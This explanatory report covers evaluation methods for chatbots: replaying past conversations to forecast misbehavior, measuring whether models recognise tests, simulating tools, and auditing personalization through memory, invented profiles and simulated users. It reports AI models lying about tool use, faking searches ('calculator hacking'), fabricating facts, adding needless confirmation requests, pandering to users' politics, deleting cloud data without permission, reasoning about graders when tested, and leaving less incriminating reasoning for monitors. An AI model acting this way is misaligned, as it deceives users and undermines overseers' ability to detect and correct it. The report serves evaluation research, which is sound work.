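The procedure starts by drawing user turns uniformly at random from conversations with the old model. If it draws the third message of a chat about a rental contract, the software keeps the conversation through that message (the prefix) and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it. The candidate model then writes a new answer in an environment as close as possible to the real product.

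Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones and write a grader for each item on the list. Each grader is a prompt that tells another model what to look for. The researchers then freeze the graders so that nobody can change a definition after seeing the outcome. The forecast is the share of answers that a grader flags.

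After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real answers. They check whether the list missed an important behavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. Using the same graders makes the predicted and measured rates comparable, but not necessarily correct. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though both rates are half the true one.

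Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehavior c when model X answers prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r_c(5.4 → 5.2), and the quantity it should match is r_c(5.4), the rate in real use. The roughly 1.3 million conversations came from four deployments:

| Model in use | Dates of conversations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
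| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The researchers also left out OpenAI employees, API traffic and the coding product Codex, and they studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer.

The graders covered 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. For this second group the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

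The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before release. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, so the researchers had not made all their choices before release.

### Which problems became more common?

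Williams and colleagues compared replay with the hard prompts OpenAI already used for launch decisions, which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 comparisons, replay was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

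Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content. In all three releases, neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the results gave no basis for predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. Replay's advantage on extremism is also uncertain, because a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three unsafe answers in 200,000.

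Replay predicted the wrong direction of change only once, for sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replayed rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 answers, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The hard prompts also wrongly predicted a decrease.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Replay was right on all four, while the hard prompts were right on two. This favors replay, but four cases are too few to be conclusive.

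There is even less evidence for the audit for new behaviors. The researchers know of only one significant new misbehavior in these deployments, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this check afterward, and the behavior was fairly common.

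An audit of real conversations found nothing new for GPT-5.4. The researchers had calculated in advance which rates such a result would rule out. A behavior with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit always catches a behavior that appears at least ten times, and one retrospective success is weak support for that assumption.

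### Does replay beat assuming no change?

The main preregistered hypothesis set replay against a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model. Replay did not win. The test used a score that measures how surprising the real outcome is under a forecast:

score = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted rate, q is the observed rate, and a lower score is better. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). The forecasts registered in March did no better (p-value 0.64).

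The April forecasts at first seemed to have a small advantage over the no-change forecast, though not a significant one (p = 0.20). The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse. Replay still beat the hard prompts after they corrected a separate error in the hard-prompt forecasts (p = 0.047), but they do not count this result as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

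The rates for individual behaviors show why the average came out nearly even. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

| | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
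| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who relied on the old rate would have missed the increase. Replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results almost cancel in the score. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low and accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Rare behaviors barely affect the average because the score counts answers, so the forecast for extremism hardly changed the result even though it was 3.5 times too low.

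Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on the behaviors that mattered most, those whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of these 11 behaviors, compared with three of the other nine. However, this grouping favors replay in the first group, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold there and by less than that in the second. A developer also does not know before release which group a behavior belongs to.

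The overall accuracy figures also need to be compared with the no-change forecast. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast for a real rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. Across all three releases, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5-fold. Most of the correlation arises because some behaviors are always a hundred times as common as others.

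Replay has therefore been useful so far for warning of particular changes, such as the tripling of lies about tools. But it can also give false reassurance, since a developer who trusted the forecast for calculator hacking would have expected the problem to almost disappear.

### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one, or because the replay software does not reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

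r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor is the prefix error, because both replays use the same model and software but different conversations. The second is the environment error, because the model and conversations are the same and only the replay software differs from the product's.

These two errors can cancel. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second replay gives 20 and the real rate is 10, then the old prefixes halved the estimate and the software doubled it. The forecast would look perfect despite both errors, and the next release might not have both.

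The environment was the main problem for most of the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off 21-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error there. The researchers suspect this happened because they generated answers with different software from the product's. They have since fixed this, but their published chat forecasts predate the fix.

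This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. However, the second replay requires conversations with the new model, so it can explain a failure only after release. Before release, the developer can run the equivalent check on the old model, but the old model's bias is only a rough guide to the new model's. In replays, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio gives 36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But correcting the forecast for help with nonviolent crime in the same way makes it worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

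Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed past conversations to predict how the model would behave. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, calls the method "still experimental" because replays of GPT-5.4 did not match that model's real traffic. It also warns that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false positives for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than the other. The forecasts for disallowed content don't account for ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected users to encounter lower rates than forecast.

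Prefix error was smaller but may be partly avoidable. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended 40 days before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. The rate of a typical behavior varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, but for the behaviors that varied most, the change of model mattered more. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments could explain some of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues chose a long window of conversations for its broader coverage, but they conclude that the most recent conversations would probably have been a better choice.

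### Do models recognize a replay as a test?

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so Williams and colleagues measured recognition with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the conversation was an alignment test, and for any reasoning about graders or oversight, which they call metagaming.

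| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The range for stated awareness covers only the alignment evaluations because the capability tests produced no stated awareness. On all three measures, replayed conversations were far closer to real ones than to tests.

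The classification result measures only whether GPT-5.2 can distinguish tests from real use when asked. The other two measures come closer to showing whether it considers this unprompted, but they detect only what the model writes down. GPT-5.2 also continued its own past conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations that contain another model's replies, and it might detect that those replies don't sound like its own.

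Newer results on coding tasks are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex. The chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays with GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Rates of metagaming, however, were almost identical in replayed and real traffic.

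### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's private logs can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 random WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of misbehavior rates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

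That is a good result for conversations two or three years old. Part of the gap may also come from the sampling design, because the private replay drew random user turns while the WildChat replay took only the last turn of each conversation. A behavior that becomes more common late in long conversations would get a different weight in the two replays.

Individual forecasts can miss by much more than the average error. Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test with five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, those forecasts could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts based on WildChat can therefore separate common problems from rare ones, but they cannot reliably show whether a new model has doubled the rate of one problem.

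Sheahan and Carroll also singled out six behaviors linked to tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. The average error was about 37 times as large for these six as for the others, though a few extreme misses can dominate such an average. The six include the four most common misbehaviors in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so WildChat is least accurate for the failures that users encounter most. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations contained none.

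Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty group rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times as large. Grading that behavior depends on comparing the model's reasoning with what it told the user.

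All of these tests used OpenAI models, as did the original WildChat conversations, so errors might be larger for another company's product.

### Old messages, new answers

In a replay, the new model answers messages that users wrote in response to the old model. Suppose the old model challenged a user's plan to stop taking a medicine, and the user's next message defends the plan. The new model answers that defense. If the new model would have agreed with the plan from the start, the user would have written a different message, perhaps asking how fast to stop, and no amount of replaying would produce that question.

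The prefix can also influence the new model directly because it contains the old model's answers. A model given several careful replies may continue in the same manner, which would pull the new model's measured rate toward the old model's. This effect disappears after release, when the new model continues from its own replies.

Both problems matter most for behaviors that build up over many turns, because replay generates only one turn. A plausible example is emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a harmful dependence on itself. Its forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. It is unclear from the published figures whether slow build-up explains the gap. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Later turns may still matter, because a simulated user may be a poor substitute for a real one.

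Prefixes from past conversations also cannot include requests that a new feature makes possible. All the releases in the study belonged to one model series, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in a replay of this size, so finding them requires other sampling methods.

### Tools that depend on the outside world

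When a model uses tools, its answer depends on what the tools return as well as on the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and call other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be worse, because the model could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

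Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

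A score near 50% means this judge could not tell simulated from real, though a better judge might. The researchers also tuned the simulator against the judge and strengthened the judge in turn. A more direct check compared rates of misbehavior. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. The original record helps most when the new model works much like the old one, so realism may fall as models diverge. In the GPT-6 Astra replay, the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

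That replay compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on identical tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. The reduction was similar, at 57%, when tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test were excluded.

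However, the monitor used the chain of thought to detect misbehavior, and OpenAI found in the same report that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the 39 missing flags may therefore be misbehavior that the monitor failed to detect. Replaying identical tasks removes differences in what users asked, but it cannot correct for a grader that detects misbehavior better in one model than in the other.

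## Should user attributes come from real accounts or invented profiles?

Replaying a conversation shows how a new model would answer the user who wrote it, but not how the answer would differ if someone else sent the same message. To measure that difference, an evaluator has to vary the user, either by recording what people receive in their own accounts (a field audit) or by inventing users (sock puppets). A real account holds whatever the product has learned about its owner, but the evaluator cannot control that information and often cannot see it. An invented profile is easy to control but may not resemble any real user.

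### Real accounts and three kinds of sock puppet

Angelina Wang and colleagues, who found Tesla in 93% of API answers and 35% of users' answers, tried both real accounts and invented profiles. They gave 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users 13 prompts and asked them to start a new chat for each. People in pilot tests had given up on longer lists. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as movies, restaurants or credit cards. The other four were benchmark questions, chosen because the API's answers to them already varied.

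On all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more across real accounts than across API runs. For example, Patagonia appeared in 91% of the API answers about companies but 37% of the answers from real accounts.

The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety by adding invented users to their API requests. A "history" puppet placed a random WildChat conversation before the prompt. A "retrieval" puppet used WildChat conversations on subjects close to the prompt, to imitate a memory system that looks up relevant chats. A "profile" puppet described the user in a few sentences. The history and retrieval puppets produced less variety than the real accounts, while the profile puppets tended to produce more.

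The way the researchers built the profiles may explain the excess. Each profile combined a random persona, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village, with five unrelated sentences, such as "I'm retired" and "I have eight grandchildren", so every puppet had a vivid and sometimes contradictory identity. Many real users had no such identity. *Personalization Double Binds* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues), which analyzes the same 800 users, reports that 40% of the ChatGPT participants had no saved memories.

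Adding some empty profiles would bring the variety closer to that of real accounts. But puppets could match that variety exactly and still get recommendations for different companies, so an evaluator should also compare how often each company appears.

Simulated users can also change a model's performance for reasons that have little to do with personalization. On the study's 514 exam questions, Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one. The added text may simply have interfered with the task.

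The drop from 93% to 35% is similarly hard to interpret. The researchers asked every participant to turn memory on, so no group used the chat product without it. The 58-point drop therefore combines the effects of personalization, the system prompt and every other layer of the interface. Each participant also sent each prompt only once, so the data cannot be used to estimate how much the answers one person receives would vary by chance.

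A rough calculation suggests that saved memories do not explain the whole drop. Suppose the Tesla figures hold for the ChatGPT participants, and the 40% with no saved memories got Tesla as often as the API recommended it. Those people alone would bring the overall rate to 0.4 × 93% = 37%, slightly above the observed 35%, even if nobody else got Tesla. More likely, the chat product recommends Tesla less often to everyone, or it used other information about participants, such as custom instructions or location. It often seemed to have access to their location. When participants checked the restaurant recommendations (excluding answers that listed only chains), they reported that 59% of ChatGPT's and 81% of Gemini's were local.

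### Turning memory off

A better way to isolate the effect of memory is to keep the person, account and interface the same and change only the memory setting. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton University audit that did this. In the last four days before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions and the effects of the tariffs, and included requests for voting advice and local election news.

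The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). They received the four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which ones had used memory.

An answer with memory and an answer without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without it did (p < 0.001), or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Turning memory on also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05). ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a short item about the audit, quotes a further finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited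 government websites slightly less often. The project describes all its results as preliminary.

An average change of 0.1 points could mean a 0.1-point change in every answer or a two-point change in one answer out of 20. In one of the project's examples, the answer given to a Democrat in Michigan scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. This example shows how large a difference can be, but not how often such differences occur, and some of the three-point difference may be due to chance.

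According to the project, ChatGPT can often still access a person's full name, general location and usage data when memory is off. Any effect of this information appears in both settings and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The 0.10 therefore measures only the effect of memory, and the effect of all the information ChatGPT has about a person could be larger.

The design also risks carry-over between questions, because with memory on, ChatGPT may draw on the first test chat during the second. An evaluator who copies this design should delete each test chat before starting the next and randomize the order of the settings.

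### Why each setting needs two answers

The second answer in each setting provides a noise floor, as twin controls did in the search-engine audits. The project's summary uses only the memory-off pairs for this purpose, while the caption of its diagram refers to pairs "in the same setting", which would include memory-on pairs too. The choice matters because memory can change how much answers vary as well as which side they favor. A measure that uses both kinds of pair is

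D = E|on − off| − ½(E|on − on′| + E|off − off′|)

Here "on" and "on′" are the scores of two separate answers with memory on, "off" and "off′" are the scores of two separate answers with memory off, and E is an average. Suppose that with memory off, ChatGPT's answer to a question scores −1 half the time and +1 half the time. The table shows three possible effects of memory.

| Scores with memory on | On-off gap | On-on gap | Off-off gap | On-off minus off-off | D | Change in average score |
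|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 |
| −2 or +2, equally often | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If memory makes every answer score +1, half of the on-off pairs differ by 2 and the other half by 0, so the average gap is 1. Two memory-off answers also differ by 1 on average. Subtracting only the off-off gap would therefore show no effect, even though memory moved the average answer one point toward the Republican side. Including the on-on gap, which is 0, gives D = 1 − ½(0 + 1) = 0.5.

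If memory instead makes the answers more erratic without favoring either party, the off-off comparison gives 1, twice the value of D. D is still not zero, because it is half the energy distance, which is zero only when two sets of scores have the same distribution. To learn whether memory favors a side, the evaluator also needs the change in the average score, with the sign reversed for one party so that a Democrat's shift to the left doesn't cancel a Republican's shift to the right.

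The project's 0.10 is a change of this kind. More erratic answers would not by themselves lean toward the participant's own party, so the 0.10 is better evidence of personalized slant than the 0.12, even though its p-value is higher. If the 0.12 comes only from off-off pairs, part of it may be due to extra variation.

With two answers per setting, each participant has four on-off gaps, one on-on gap and one off-off gap per question. One person's D can be negative by chance, so the evaluator averages over many people.

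### How a chatbot learns who is asking

Turning memory on and off tests the combined effect of everything stored about a person. To study one attribute, such as gender or political party, an evaluator has to signal it to the model, and the choice of signal can determine the result.

| Signal | What the model receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A name in the prompt or settings | Suggests gender, race and perhaps age together |
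| Stated identity | A sentence such as "I am a woman" | Draws attention to something users may rarely mention |
| Persona | A description of an invented person | Combines facts that seldom occur together |
| Inferred history | Earlier messages that imply the attribute | Leaves unclear what the model inferred |

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., 2025) used names to study demographic bias. A name is a realistic signal, since 251 of the 400 ChatGPT participants in the field study had entered theirs in the settings. But changing "Emily Miller" to "Darnell Pierre" changes both gender and race, so a difference in the answers could come from either. Researchers would also find it hard to confirm that the model used the name. When those 251 people asked ChatGPT for their name, it told 39% of them that it did not know.

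Stating a user's identity in the prompt can have a large effect. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested prompts that ended with a statement such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". GPT-4o mini then recommended the movie *Black Panther* to 100% of the Black users and 6% of the White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no man. In the field study, 200 of the 400 ChatGPT users were Black, and only one of the 400 was recommended *Black Panther*. Even if that user was Black, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among Black users extends only to about 3%.

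The interface may explain some of this contrast, because the stated identities did not go through participants' accounts. The wording is a more obvious cause, because "keep in mind" is an instruction to use the attribute, so the test measures how the model follows it. Prompts with only a name also produced larger group differences than the field study, where most differences by race or gender were not statistically significant. Haircuts were one clear exception, as both chatbots gave men and women different suggestions.

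Real groups may also receive similar answers because the chatbot lacks information about who belongs to which group. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, two of whom identified as queer men. Stating each user's identity to the chatbot removes such mistakes. A field audit includes them in its comparison of groups, as it should if the aim is to measure what people receive.

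A signal placed in a product's memory seems more realistic, but it is hard to control. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a Republican and a Democratic persona through views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, without naming a party. Entering these views as custom instructions was simple, but getting ChatGPT to save them to memory was not. At first, the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved none of them. It stored the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages of discussion, and then immediately saved single sentences on guns and diversity programs. For the Republican persona, it saved nothing after 11 messages in favor of gun rights.

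The two personas were written as mirror images, but ChatGPT could end up storing different amounts of information about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that ChatGPT had also created 96% of 2,050 real memories without a user's request. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that answers to eight other questions followed each persona's politics, whether the views came from memory or from custom instructions. But they used only one account for each memory persona, so differences between the accounts could have contributed.

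The audit *AI Pandering* (2026) used a language model to play users with various political views. These users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, signaling their politics through the conversation without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and adapted most to extreme personas. Random drift would move a chatbot toward the user's view in about half of conversations, so a rate near 60% is much weaker evidence of adaptation than a rate near 90%.

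This effect looks far larger than Princeton's 0.10 standard deviations, possibly because the two audits measured different situations. The invented users argued for their views in the same conversation. The Princeton participants sent standard questions, and ChatGPT could learn their politics only from what it had kept from earlier chats. A chatbot may adapt a great deal to someone who is arguing with it and very little when the same person next asks a neutral question.

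### Can a model play the user?

The size of the effect in *AI Pandering* also depends on whether a language model behaves like the people it plays. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by running the same experiment with real people and with simulations of them. They brought back 530 participants, from 52 countries, from an earlier study. Each person talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o played each participant using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted AI to behave.

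In one version, GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. The researchers also checked how often people's numerical ratings agreed with their own rankings, which gives a realistic upper limit for GPT-4o's agreement with those rankings.

| Method | How often it identified the person's favorite model |
|---|---|
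| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The simulations did much better when averaged over everyone, with the models' overall scores from simulated users correlating at 0.98 or more with their scores from real people. This supports using simulated users to find large differences between models, although only four models took part, and GPT-4o reversed the top two when it ranked the human conversations. It gives much less support for using a simulation to learn how a particular kind of person would react.

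Part of the problem was that GPT-4o strongly favored whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers randomized the order, so this bias did not favor any one model, but it added noise to each ranking. An evaluator who always presented the models in the same order would have mistaken the bias for a preference for a particular model.

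The simulated users also talked differently from real people. They chose topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised abortion, UK immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A grading model rated messages on scales from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 2.3 for naturalness and 3.4 for sycophancy toward the chatbot, while real people averaged 7.3 and 1.2. Simulated users also often repeated details from their profiles word for word, which real people rarely did. In a test of whether a model can infer a user's attributes, they could therefore state outright an attribute that their messages should only hint at.

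The chatbots responded to these differences, and their own sycophancy was 0.41 points higher with simulated users than with real ones. In longer conversations, a chatbot's next reply tended to be more sycophantic after a real person became more sycophantic, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. Simulated users could therefore lead evaluators to overestimate sycophancy in short conversations and miss how it builds up in long ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it only a written profile, so newer simulators may behave more like real users. An evaluator can check this by running the same comparison on a small group of real users.

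### One attribute at a time

Changing one attribute in a profile can miss a difference that real groups experience. Suppose a chatbot ignores gender and recommends a premium credit card to 50% of users whose history suggests a high income and to 10% of everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have such a history, the chatbot recommends the card to 34% of men (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%) and 26% of women, but a comparison of two profiles that differ only in gender would show no difference.

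Both results are correct. The profiles show that gender itself has no effect on the recommendation, which matters for a claim of direct discrimination. The eight-point gap is the difference men and women experience. In the field study, Gemini recommended cards with slightly lower annual fees and neighborhoods with slightly lower incomes to women than to men, though gender may not have been the cause.

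Changing one attribute can also create a profile that hardly anyone would have. If a profile lists the job, hobbies and spending of a typical 70-year-old and the evaluator changes only the age to 19, the model is responding to a very unusual teenager. The evaluation still measures a causal effect of age, but it measures that effect for an unusual combination of attributes.

A compromise is to start with profiles that real users have donated, change one attribute in each, and average the resulting differences in the model's outputs. This estimates the attribute's causal effect across realistic backgrounds. Choosing the edits still requires judgment. For example, changing a user's gender makes the profile incoherent if another memory mentions her pregnancy, but removing the pregnancy too means that more than one fact has changed.

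### Who takes part, and what they hide

Donated profiles and field audits both depend on who agrees to help. In the field study, participants were disproportionately between 25 and 44 and probably more used to technology than the general public. The Princeton participants had to let an extension send questions through their accounts. People with very private chat histories may refuse, and ChatGPT may have stored a lot of information about them.

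Among ChatGPT users with saved memories, 21% agreed to share them for nothing and 44% agreed for 40 cents. Even with payment, sock puppets built from these memories would leave out more than half of the people asked, and perhaps the most sensitive memories.

Dropout can do as much damage. Of the 1,606 people who started the field survey, 800 finished. Some of those who left did not want to create or log into a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. Losing people without accounts may do little harm, since they do not use the personalized product, but losing account holders who would rather not log in is worse. Among those who finished, 35% received Tesla. The rate among all 1,606 could be anywhere from 17%, if nobody who left would have received Tesla, to 68%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who left.

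Participants who stay in the study do not always follow instructions. The researchers checked 32 working links to participants' chats and found earlier conversation in four, although the survey had asked for a new chat each time. An extension that opens the chat and sends the prompt itself, as in the Princeton audit, avoids this mistake.

Participants in that audit read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. This protects their privacy, but personal details are more likely to appear in answers that use memory. Suppose participants hid a sentence in a tenth of the memory-on answers, and each hidden sentence would have moved the score one point toward their own party. The measured shift would be 0.1 points too small, an error about as large as the effect the project reported. A judge might also guess which answers used memory from a gap in the text or from a reference to the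 user's job that nobody removed. An evaluator can record how much text people hide in each setting, then repeat the analysis using only questions for which they hid nothing.

Reweighting can correct some of the imbalance among participants, as it can for topics. Suppose Tesla appeared in 25% of answers to people with saved memories and 50% of answers to people without them. In a sample where 60% have saved memories, the overall rate would be 35%. If 85% of the product's users had saved memories, the reweighted rate would be 0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 50% ≈ 29%.

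The correction fails if people don't take part because of what their chatbot's memory contains, and weighting by age, race or party will not fix this. The Princeton participants reported their politics, ChatGPT use and demographics before the test questions. An evaluator can also ask about memory settings at that point and keep the answers of people who later drop out, which at least shows how those people differ from the ones who finish.

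## How should conversation history and memory be sampled?

Two people with the same memory setting can send a model very different inputs. One may have an empty memory and a new chat, while the other has two years of saved facts and is 40 messages into a conversation. To test in realistic conditions, an evaluator has to sample users, what their saved memories contain, and how far into a conversation they are.

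### What an evaluator can control

Context comes in five main forms. Help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*) and Google (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*) show that an evaluator controls some of them much better than others.

| Form | Set | Read | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Both sides through the API, only the user's side in an app | Fully | Start a new chat |
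| Custom instructions | Exact text | Fully | Delete the text |
| Stored facts | Type them in (Gemini), edit them (Claude) or ask the chatbot to remember them | As a list | In settings |
| Summary of past chats | Corrections only | A high-level view that can omit details | In settings |
| Retrieved chats | Only by holding those chats first | Citations under an answer, sometimes incomplete | In settings |

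By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics to memory. An evaluator who wants Claude's memory to include a user's conservative politics has to turn on a setting that many real conservatives may have left off. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited earlier context in rare, high-risk situations, so a self-harm test that requires a user with no history needs a new account.

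An evaluator can also load a whole memory at once. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes how to transfer memory from another chatbot, but the feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

### What real memories contain

Two sets of donated data show what ChatGPT has saved about people. Zannettou and colleagues studied 2,050 memories from 65 people. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analyzed 12,112 memories from 766 people. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, since GPT-5 labeled the memories, the work took a few hours, and some of the results may be wrong.

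About 65% of the ChatGPT memories Garimella studied contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as wanting short answers. Names appear in 14.6%, jobs or employers in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Another 5.8% identify someone other than the user, such as a child or a coworker. Only 0.6% show any sign that the user asked ChatGPT to remember something.

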